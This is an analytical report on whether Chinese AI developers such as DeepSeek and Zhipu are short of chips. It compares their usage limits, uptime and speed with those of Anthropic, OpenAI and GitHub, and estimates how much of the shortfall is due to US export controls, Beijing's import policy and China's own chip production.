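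In the 2024 interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. He was answering a question about fundraising half a year before DeepSeek launched its app, so he must have meant chips for research. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data use were less efficient. Here too he was talking about training, and he attributed part of the problem to Chinese engineering.

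DeepSeek's researchers don't seem to have felt much of a shortage at the time. Fortune (2025) reports that Liang said anyone at the company with a good idea could use its training clusters at any time. He may have exaggerated to attract researchers. DeepSeek was also training much smaller models then, and a company can let its researchers run small experiments freely and still lack the chips for a large one.

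### When serving crowds out research

Lin Junyang said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026 that American developers were putting massive computing resources into next-generation research, while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). He estimated the American advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times.

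Lin said that serving users took most of the chips and left researchers with too few. He did not say that users were going without. If Zhou and colleagues are right that DeepSeek kept its chips for research, its users were the ones short of computing power in 2025. Alibaba has more reason than DeepSeek to put customers first, because it sells cloud services.

Serving users can make the gap in computing power for research much larger than the gap in total computing power. Suppose a Chinese developer has 100 nodes and uses 80 to serve users, which leaves 20 for research. An American competitor with ten times as many nodes and three times as many requests would use 240 for serving and have 760 left for research, 38 times as many as the Chinese developer. If Lin is right, some Chinese companies with good services may be badly short of chips, and a count of outages and sales caps would miss them.

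Lin had some reason to stress the shortage, since it gives a research team an excuse for being behind. It is less clear that his employer benefited, because a cloud company doesn't normally want customers to hear that its machines are nearly full.

According to eWeek, Tang Jie warned at the same summit that the gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies have many models they have not released. He was talking about the quality of models, not whether Zhipu could serve its customers. Zhipu capped sales of its coding plan less than two weeks later, but Tang's remark is not evidence of why it did so.

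Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years. He agreed that China needed to make better chips, but he also wanted companies to shift resources from deployment to basic research and thought Chinese researchers lacked "a risk-taking spirit".

### What Tencent and Alibaba told shareholders

In May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, Martin Lau said on Tencent's earnings call that the company had a strong stockpile of chips and could train several more generations of models with it. This is probably the best-known claim by a Chinese executive that his company had enough chips. Lau also said that serving users was the larger need, which he hoped to meet with more efficient software, smaller models and other chips available in China. So he was more confident about training than about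 serving, the reverse of what Liang told his investors a year later.

By November 2025, Tencent was spending less on equipment than it had forecast, which its executives attributed to the supply of AI chips. They said the company had enough chips for its own use, but that its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more. Tencent uses its chips for its own products first and rents out the rest, so a shortage reduces its cloud business first.

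Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in the same month that the company could not install new servers as fast as customers' orders were growing. He described component shortages across the global industry, so his statement supports the worldwide-shortage explanation at least as much as the export-control one.

These are the best public statements about compute for serving users. Tencent and Alibaba are both publicly listed, and their executives risk penalties and lawsuits if they mislead shareholders. But they can still choose a flattering explanation. Tencent had to explain why it was spending less than planned, and a chip shortage is a more comfortable reason to give than doubts about AI. Alibaba had less need for an excuse because its cloud business was growing quickly.

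Lau's optimism in May and the complaints in November don't necessarily contradict each other, because a stockpile big enough to train a few models may be too small to serve them as customers use them more.

### How far to trust the leaked transcript

The most detailed statements come from Liang's meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, which became public in late July. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) describes about two and a half hours of talk by Liang and an hour of questions. The text runs to about 34,000 Chinese characters, and an investor in DeepSeek vouched for it.

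People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg reporters Fan and Li that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors during the first round. The reporters had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not respond to their questions. Liang's frustration suggests that at least some of the reports were accurate or close to it, but it does not confirm any particular number.

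The text was produced by speech recognition and tidied up by an AI system, and it has obvious errors. For example, it mentions "V3.2 Flash", by which Liang presumably meant V4-Flash. Summaries added more mistakes. The page description on 虎嗅网, which published the text, says that China has only 20,000 H-series equivalents, but Liang was talking about DeepSeek alone. Despite its title, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates only selected questions and answers, and it leaves out the passages on how many chips DeepSeek had.

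Some of the numbers are consistent with each other. Liang repeatedly said that DeepSeek was allocated 16,000 Huawei chips and that they were equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Elsewhere he equated 200,000 Huawei chips with 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which is the same four-to-one ratio. If the transcription software had misheard one of these numbers, the ratios probably wouldn't match. The match doesn't show whether Liang was right or honest.

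### What Liang said about research

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek differed from American companies only in resources. According to the circulated transcript, he said the difference arose because chips were hard to buy in China and Chinese companies invested less capital.

He believed that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese ones used tens of billions. Training a model of the American size would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. DeepSeek was not going to try, and instead hoped to start training a model that used about 150 billion parameters for each token by the end of 2026. He also blamed the shortage for a gap in talent, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so learn less.

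In November, Yicai used one of these remarks to help explain DeepSeek's new limits on free users. It quoted Liang as saying that his team knew how to train its models but lacked the computing power, and it dated the meeting to July. Liang was not talking about the chatbot, and he spoke six months before the limits. Yicai's inference is still reasonable, because a company that is short of chips for training has fewer to spare for its chatbot.

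Liang did not blame chips for everything, which suggests he was not using them as an excuse for every weakness. In the answers translated by The Low Down, he said that time limited DeepSeek's progress in labelling high-quality training data, and that more money or chips would not speed it up. He also said that exploratory work on continual learning, which he considered the next big problem, needed ideas and very few chips.

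Earlier in the meeting, he argued that only the loss of its staff could stop DeepSeek from building artificial general intelligence, and that other problems would delay it by a year or so at most. As part of that argument, he said DeepSeek was short of neither money nor resources. This seems to conflict with his later complaint, but he evidently thought a shortage of chips was a serious problem that DeepSeek could survive.

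### What Liang said about serving

More surprisingly, Liang said that with current technology, sales of AI to companies would grow quickly but demand, "not computing power", would ultimately limit them. DeepSeek set its API prices so that a server paid for itself in ten months. If the server lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost. With returns like that, Liang said, he would buy more servers for customers if there were enough work for the machines.

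Yet he also said that he wanted to buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price. He was willing to pay a premium, and his only worry was that too few would be on sale. He said DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan on chips that year. The funding round raised about 50 billion yuan, so he expected trouble spending even two fifths of it. This is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips rather than money, at least for the models it was training at the time.

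The two claims could both be true if DeepSeek wanted most of the additional chips for research. In that case, DeepSeek would have been short of chips in May 2026 but not very short of capacity to serve its users. Cunningham's estimate in July is consistent with this: he found that the 16,000 Huawei chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's serving load at the time.

In one case, though, Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had priced a model high because it feared too much demand, and had later cut the price to a quarter of the original. He did not name the model, but the size of the cut matches V4-Pro. Liang also tied sales to chip supply, saying that annual revenue of several hundred million dollars was quite possible if demand kept growing and DeepSeek could buy more chips.

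Liang's claim about limited demand is more credible than most of what he said, because it did not help him. Founders raising money usually tell investors that demand is enormous and that they need the money to meet it. Liang had a reason to play down sales, since he wanted investors who would let him concentrate on research, but he could have done so without telling them that the market was limited.

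The claim soon went out of date, though. By mid-November, use of DeepSeek's models had grown so much that the company was rationing its free chatbot. Liang had also said that DeepSeek could double its prices without losing much use, and that cutting them further would hardly increase it. He may have been right about prices, because most of the later growth came from agents and continued after DeepSeek introduced higher peak-hour prices. But he seems to have underestimated how much agents would use the models, so his remarks in May are weak evidence about the shortage in November.

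### Who gains by blaming chips

Liang was asking for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he was speaking in private, and the host asked the investors not to share numbers, including the number of chips, so he was probably not trying to influence Washington or Beijing.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". A founder would have little reason to invent this, since it could do DeepSeek serious harm by giving American investigators a reason to look at its suppliers. The admission also weakens the case that export controls left DeepSeek with no way to get more chips. The controls apparently made Nvidia chips scarcer and riskier to buy, but DeepSeek still expected large deliveries in the following months,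 almost all of them from Nvidia.

ChinaTalk asks who in the audience might have leaked the meeting to undermine Liang. The leaker may also have had a motive to alter the text. The investor's confirmation makes large changes unlikely but doesn't rule out a few small ones.

Chinese companies that want looser controls have a more complicated incentive. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. The most frequent request to the United States was to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also argued that a shortage of computing power makes AI less safe, because developers with too few chips test less thoroughly. That argument suits them, but a developer short of chips probably would cut testing before it cut service to paying customers.

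However, complaining about the controls may not be good lobbying, because their American supporters want Chinese companies to be short of chips and treat such complaints as proof that the policy works. A company that wants the rules lifted might do better to say that they are useless, which may be one reason to treat the milder statements at the conference with some caution also. Graylin concluded that the scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis": developers still wanted more good chips but had reorganised their work around the lack of them, which took considerable engineering time.

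Chinese companies also face mixed incentives at home. A company that wants subsidies or a larger share of Huawei's output benefits from claiming a shortage. But Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips, and in January 2026 it urged some of them to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200, according to eWeek. An executive who publicly calls Chinese chips inadequate contradicts that policy, so public statements may well understate how much companies want to buy from Nvidia.

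Liang took a position in between, even in private. He thought that within a year people would stop seeing the software for Chinese chips as a problem, a view Beijing would welcome. But he said Huawei could not make enough of the chips, and he expected production to remain a bottleneck through 2028.

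## Whether American developers ration their services as much

American developers also rationed their services in 2025 and 2026, although no export control stops them from buying chips. A sales cap or quota in China is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the controls. A lasting difference between the two countries in how severe shortages are, or in how quickly companies with similar growth recover from them, would be better evidence. By late 2026, DeepSeek's service was about as fast and reliable as Anthropic's. But Anthropic recovered from its worst shortage within a month or two, much sooner than Zhipu did.

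### OpenAI's image generator

In late March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users made huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's chief executive said the demand was "melting" the company's chips, as quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*. He announced temporary limits without saying how strict they were. Free users had lost the new tool altogether a day earlier, and the limits also applied to paying users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s ‘GPUs are melting’ over Ghibli trend, places limits for paid users*.

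ChatGPT still accepted new users, and a million signed up within an hour (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*). Two months earlier, DeepSeek had restricted registrations and then stopped selling API credit for 19 days.

OpenAI had an easier choice than DeepSeek because it could limit one feature that used a lot of computing power and keep the ordinary chatbot running, whereas DeepSeek's new users had mostly come for R1 itself. OpenAI still ran short of chips within days, even though it had far more of them than DeepSeek.

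### Anthropic's limits

In July 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet had slowed by 40% since its launch, to just above 45 tokens per second. They said it slowed because Anthropic lacked computing power and had to process more requests together, as DeepSeek did. Comparable models from OpenAI and Google, which had more computing power, were much faster.

Claude's users still waited less than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek generated 25 tokens per second, and the updated R1 used more than three times as many tokens as Claude on the same tests. An answer that takes Claude 1,000 tokens and 22 seconds would therefore take R1 at least two minutes.

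Later that month, Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers, in addition to an existing limit that reset every five hours. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and mentioned a customer on a $200 plan who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). The limits took effect on 28 August and allowed roughly 40 to 80 hours of Claude Sonnet 4 a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August* (2025). Anthropic also wanted to stop people from sharing accounts.

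Weekly limits and five-hour limits serve different purposes. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, says the session limits on its coding assistant, Copilot, mainly prevent overload at peak times. It introduced weekly limits because long-running agents had become too expensive. A weekly limit does little to reduce peak demand, since use at quiet hours counts as much as use at busy ones. Anthropic therefore probably introduced its 2025 limits more to control costs than because it was short of machines at busy hours.

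In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic clearly struggled to meet peak demand. On 26 March, an employee announced that five-hour allowances would run down faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, while weekly allowances stayed the same. Those hours cover the morning in New York and much of the afternoon in Europe. The company expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some heavy users reported using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American.

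On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw and similar agents. Subscribers could still run these agents with Claude by paying for their usage. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the change raised some users' costs by up to 50 times.

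OpenAI also became less generous that spring. It ended an offer of double limits on its coding assistant, Codex, and began charging by the token instead of by the message, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI companies are tightening token limits*. It was also closing its video service, Sora, as Codex reached four million developers a week. IsDown (2026) lists a June incident in which some Codex users got the error "Selected Model is at Capacity".

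### Closed sign-ups at GitHub

The closest American parallel to Zhipu's sales cap is GitHub's pause on new Copilot subscriptions. GitHub stopped selling its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans on 20 April 2026 and some business subscriptions two days later, but kept the free plan open, according to VibecodedThis's *GitHub Pauses New Copilot Sign-Ups and Tightens Limits*. GitHub also tightened limits for existing customers, removed Anthropic's expensive Opus models from the Pro plan and offered refunds.

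On 1 June, GitHub was billing existing customers in credits but still refusing new customers (GitHub, 2026). It began to reopen sign-ups on 17 June and expected the reopening to take another couple of weeks (GitHub, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). The complete pause had lasted 58 days, three times as long as DeepSeek's suspension of top-ups in 2025.

GitHub paused sales at least partly for financial reasons. It said a handful of requests could now cost more than a customer's monthly fee. More chips would not have solved that problem, and GitHub reopened sales after changing its prices, without announcing any new machines.

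Zhipu took much the same steps, capping sales of a flat-fee coding plan, giving refunds and later introducing credits. But GitHub introduced credits within six weeks of its pause, while Zhipu took six months. A company could switch to credits quickly without more chips, so Zhipu's delay may reflect slower management or fear of losing customers.

### Service availability

OpenAI (2026), Anthropic (2026) and DeepSeek (2025) publish the share of time their services worked over roughly the previous 90 days. The table also includes Anthropic's figure for April, which Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026) copies, and an outside monitor's estimate for DeepSeek from Pulsetic's *DeepSeek vs. OpenAI*. The last two rows show the DeepSeek figures for August to October.

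| Service | Period of about 90 days | Availability | Hours lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek API | To 24 December 2025 | 99.95% | 1 | DeepSeek |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic API | To 16 April 2026 | 98.94% | 23 | Remote OpenClaw |
| DeepSeek, all services | To May 2026 | 99.00% | 22 | Pulsetic |
| Anthropic API | To 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 18 | Anthropic |
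| Anthropic API | To 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 12 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek API, V4.1-Flash | August to October 2026 | 99.46% | 12 | 中国新闻周刊 |
| DeepSeek API, V4-Pro | August to October 2026 | 99.74% | 6 | 中国新闻周刊 |

DeepSeek and Anthropic were about equally unreliable in spring 2026. Later in the year, Anthropic's API and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had the same availability, and V4-Pro's was slightly higher. OpenAI was much more reliable than either company. The two American companies differed more from each other than Anthropic did from DeepSeek, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how often its service fails.

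OpenAI's result is somewhat flattering because it averages all models, customer types and error types, so serious trouble with one popular model may hardly affect the average. Pulsetic gives OpenAI 100%, probably because it checks only whether the website loads.

These percentages don't measure rationing, though. A subscriber who has reached a weekly limit can't use the service, but the status page still shows it as operational. IsDown also lists DeepSeek's 18 days of degraded service in February 2025 as a minor incident.

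Comparing incident counts is even less useful. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) lists 43 OpenAI incidents in October, while DeepSeek had ten failures in the six weeks from 2 October. But OpenAI has many more products, and its list includes billing and advertising faults.

The causes also vary. Anthropic's status page lists eight incidents between 12 and 24 August in which requests to its models produced errors. Four began during the weekday hours that Anthropic treated as its peak in March, which make up only 18% of the week. Heavy use may have contributed to some of them, but eight incidents are too few to be sure. In November, Anthropic (2026) reported many problems with logins, payments and connections to other companies' software. The only incident it labelled as overload in the first 17 days of that month lasted four minutes.

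### Speed

DeepSeek has caught up with American developers in speed. Its V4-Pro generated 29 tokens per second in spring 2026, according to Dataconomy's *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, High Effort)*, and the version it released in August generated about 78. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, measured Claude Opus 5 at 52 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 in a September comparison, *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*. It measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 104 in *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*.

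These speeds are only a rough guide to which companies have enough chips, since a smaller model runs faster on the same machines. Comparing companies that serve the same model avoids this problem. In 2025, DeepSeek was one of the slowest hosts of its own R1 model. When Artificial Analysis tested the April version of V4-Pro, DeepSeek took 27 seconds to begin answering, the third-shortest wait, while Microsoft's Azure cloud took 13 seconds.

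DeepSeek was also the third-fastest host of the August version. It took 19.3 minutes to complete an average test task, compared with 13.0 at Baseten, an American company, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek was the cheapest host in both tests. For the April version, it charged $0.18 per million tokens, averaged across different kinds of token, while the next cheapest host charged $0.59. Its customers are not obviously worse off, since they pay much less for the slower service.

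By this measure, DeepSeek was no longer severely short of computing power for its paying customers in late summer. It could still have had too few machines to give free users the same service, as it told them in November.

### How soon the limits eased

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing power in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The deal gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. That month, Liang told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips in total.

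On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for paid Claude Code plans and raised its API limits. It also stopped making limits run down faster at peak hours, a restriction that had lasted one to two months. From 13 May, it raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

Anthropic later took back part of that increase. From 14 September, the weekly limits were 25% above the old standard but 17% below the summer level, according to a statement quoted by Reece (2026). In October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its most expensive plan but kept the weekly one, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). By then it was apparently less worried about peaks in demand than about the total cost of serving heavy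 users.

The table compares how long the main restrictions lasted.

| Company | Restriction | Duration | What ended or eased it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowances ran down faster at peak hours | One to two months in spring 2026 | A rented data centre |
| GitHub | No new paid individual plans | 58 days, then a gradual reopening | New billing, perhaps with more capacity |
| DeepSeek | No API top-ups | 19 days in February 2025 | Unclear; perhaps better software |
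| Zhipu | Capped sales, then faster use of allowances at peak hours | From January 2026 until at least late summer | Credits and free use at night helped |
| Moonshot | No new consumer subscriptions | From 19 July 2026; no timetable | Added capacity, according to its plan |
| DeepSeek | Quotas and other limits for free users | From 15 November 2026; in force on 23 November | No end announced |

Zhipu is the clearest case of a slow recovery, since it still had to discourage use at peak hours with higher charges months after it had added machines. A company with enough chips might also charge more at peak hours, so that fewer machines sit idle at night. Zhipu's charges are better evidence of a shortage because slow answers and errors had already made it limit sales.

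### What American and Chinese companies could get

Anthropic was lucky that a finished data centre was available. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, as saying that his AI company had already moved its training elsewhere. Developers in any country wait much longer if they have to build a data centre. Anthropic expected nearly a gigawatt of new capacity from Amazon by the end of 2026, but nothing from its agreement with Google and Broadcom until 2027. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia will not be ready before late 2027.

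Anthropic could rent machines while it waited for new ones. Its contracts that spring also included $30 billion of computing on Microsoft's cloud. Liang, by contrast, doubted that DeepSeek could find 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) worth of chips to buy that year.

In the same months, Chinese developers could try to buy H200s, though Beijing discouraged it, or rent from Chinese clouds, whose prices had just risen. They could also still rent American chips in other countries. DeepSeek received most of its existing hardware that spring, so the restrictions had not stopped deliveries.

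American companies also had to wait for chips. According to the AI-generated summary of Caixin's April article, TSMC's factories were the main bottleneck for new data centres. TSMC was building three more factories for its most advanced chips, but none was due to start production before 2027.

### Money, prices and growth

Anthropic may have recovered faster because it had more money. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the time of the SpaceX deal. Liang thought DeepSeek could earn several hundred million dollars a year, and Zhipu earned less than $30 million in the first half of 2025. Even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, a Chinese start-up couldn't have signed a contract as large as Anthropic's.

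Fast Company Middle East reports that Zhipu kept only 3% of its API revenue after direct costs in 2024 and 19% in 2025, which left little to spend on machines. Zhipu then raised API prices by 83% in early 2026 and announced a further 8% increase for its latest models in April. Serving models also cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than half of their revenue, but they could raise far more from investors than Zhipu could.

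Heim told Scientific American that OpenAI had more computing power than Anthropic. He said Anthropic's problem was that unused data centres are very expensive and nobody can forecast demand accurately. A former employee of several AI companies told Axios that Anthropic emphasised efficiency, while OpenAI assumed it could always raise more capital. Anthropic's caution therefore probably caused part of its shortage. Chinese developers with less money had even more reason to be cautious.

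Some companies also attracted demand they could have avoided. In April, Alibaba offered its Qwen 3.6 model free through OpenRouter, and people used nearly 1.5 trillion tokens in a day. Alibaba reportedly withdrew its basic coding package that same month. It may have wanted to win over developers who would later pay for its cloud, but a company desperately short of computing power would hardly have made the free offer.

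Different growth rates make the comparison even harder. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in about five months, while use of DeepSeek's most popular model on OpenRouter grew eightfold in 15 weeks. Revenue and tokens are different measures, but DeepSeek may well have faced the faster increase. Growth that fast could be enough to explain why a company fell behind demand, even without American controls.

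DeepSeek's November limits may allow a fairer comparison, because the company was well funded by then and a lack of money is a less convincing explanation than it was for Zhipu. But it is too early to compare them with a restriction that Anthropic kept for one to two months. If DeepSeek still rations its chatbot next spring for lack of computing power, and demand has grown no faster than Anthropic's did, there will be much stronger evidence that Chinese developers have more trouble getting chips than American ones.

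## Where the chip shortage comes from

Zhipu's public search for machines and Liang Wenfeng's trouble spending his money suggest that Chinese developers are short of good chips. Washington restricts what Nvidia may sell them, and Beijing restricts what they may buy. Chinese factories make too few chips, buyers everywhere are waiting for the same manufacturing capacity, and some of the start-ups can't afford much. By a rough calculation, US licensing accounts for between a third and three quarters of the 2026 shortfall in H200s, which are imported. The figures needed to make a similar estimate for chips made in China are missing.

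### The H20 ban and the sales that never came back

Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the spring quarter of 2025 before the H20 restriction took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. At an assumed $12,000 per chip, these actual and expected losses of $10.5 billion come to about 875,000 chips, almost 400 times as many as DeepSeek used to serve its users at its peak that February. Some customers were probably stockpiling because they expected a ban, so their normal needs were lower than these figures suggest.

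The US government caused almost all of the shortfall during those few months. Chinese companies wanted the chips and had the money to buy them, and the Chinese government had not yet objected.

The US government allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again that summer, but they did not recover. Chinese authorities had by then raised security concerns about the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. If the US rule had been the only obstacle, sales should have returned to billions of dollars.

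### How many H200s reached Chinese buyers

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect its share as a tariff.

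US officials approved just over a quarter of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to send to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered December 2025 to May 2026 and included chips from both Nvidia and AMD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May.

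Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly. In mid-July, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, but in November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

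Nvidia has not published how many chips it sold, but the number can be estimated from its revenue. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion in revenue equals 80,000 chips. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue, according to iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). At the same price, those sales add at most another 30,000 chips.

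| Stage | Chips | Share of chips requested |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million | 100% |
| US officials approved | 879,868 | 26% |
| Nvidia sold by late October (estimate) | 80,000 to 110,000 | 2% to 3% |

The first two rows include AMD's chips and the last does not, so the real total may be somewhat higher.

The H200s came too late to prevent most of the shortages of 2026. Zhipu capped its sales in January, six months before the first meaningful deliveries, and Moonshot paused subscriptions in July. The large internet groups were also first in line, with 150,000 of the approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Zhipu could not legally have bought any without a special licence, because the US government had put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025. It could only hope to rent some from a cloud company.

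### Beijing's part

US officials had cleared several Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese officials decide on each import separately. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst cited by Inquisitr, blamed Beijing for the low H200 sales.

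Companies could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that the city lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so one company's full allowance would need about 130 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The US share of the shortage depends on how many chips companies would actually have bought. By the table's figures, US officials held back 2.5 million of the roughly 3.3 million chips that companies requested and didn't get, or about three quarters. But companies probably requested more than they would have bought. At $30,000 each, the 3.4 million chips they requested would cost $102 billion, slightly more than Bank of America's high estimate of Chinese capital spending for 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of under $40 billion would buy about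 1.3 million H200s. If that was the real demand, the US held back only about 420,000 of the 1.2 million missing chips, or about a third.

Beijing caused only part of the remaining shortfall. Some approved chips may still have been in Nvidia's production queue, and some buyers may have changed their minds. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping.

These shares attribute each blocked chip to the government that stopped it first, so they don't show what would happen if one government changed its policy. If Washington had approved all 3.4 million chips, Beijing would probably have kept out most of the additional ones. If Beijing alone had relaxed its policy, Chinese companies could have bought up to 880,000 chips instead of 110,000. A change in Beijing's policy would therefore probably have helped more in 2026 than further US approvals. But Beijing might never have adopted this policy if US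 controls had not made dependence on Nvidia so risky.

### Chips abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries, and the amounts may have been large. According to Inquisitr, customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue. If this refers to the latest quarter, it comes to $11 billion, of which H200s and related chips were only $2.4 billion. Graphics cards and other products outside the data centre business can't make up much of the remaining $8.6 billion, because Nvidia sold only $8.2 billion of these worldwide (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). So much of it was probably data centre equipment, perhaps including chips that Chinese companies installed overseas.

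In November 2026, a US rule sharply restricted this route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, about a third of the number DeepSeek used to serve its users in February 2025. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, and an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among linked sites.

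Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. If Chinese developers depend heavily on chips abroad, their services should get noticeably worse in the spring.

Smuggling may have provided more chips than the H200 licences did. Nanos and colleagues estimate that 1.5 gigawatts of hardware was smuggled into China. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that would be more than a million chips of the H200's generation, or fewer if many were newer models that draw more power. A million chips is about ten times the number of H200s that Nvidia had sold to China by October. The smuggled chips arrived over several years, and it isn't clear how many ended up with companies that serve models to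 the public. But if the estimate is roughly right, the export controls kept out far fewer chips than the licence figures suggest.

### How many chips China can make

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. By Cunningham's ratio of three to five 910Cs per Nvidia GB300, they could do as much serving work as 120,000 to 200,000 GB300s. Huawei has not published its shipments, so it is unclear how close it came to that target. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia alone would need more than a quarter as many chips as Huawei's 2026 target for the 910C.

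Other Chinese chipmakers supply less. Cunningham gives an estimate of 142,000 AI chips for Cambricon in 2025, and reports that Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year and that more than 10,000 Biren chips were in use. Alibaba and Baidu also design chips for their own clouds.

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers are gaining market share quickly, but this doesn't mean they are filling the gap, because their share also rises when Nvidia sells less. If Chinese companies and Nvidia each sell 500,000 chips and Nvidia's sales then fall to 100,000, the Chinese share rises from 50% to 83% even though Chinese companies sell no more chips than before.

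US and allied controls stop Chinese factories from buying the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The factories instead use older machines and repeat the printing steps several times, so each wafer takes longer and more chips come out faulty. A wafer with room for 60 large chips produces 36 good ones if 60% work, but only 18 if 30% do. US controls have also stopped Huawei from ordering its chips from TSMC since 2020.

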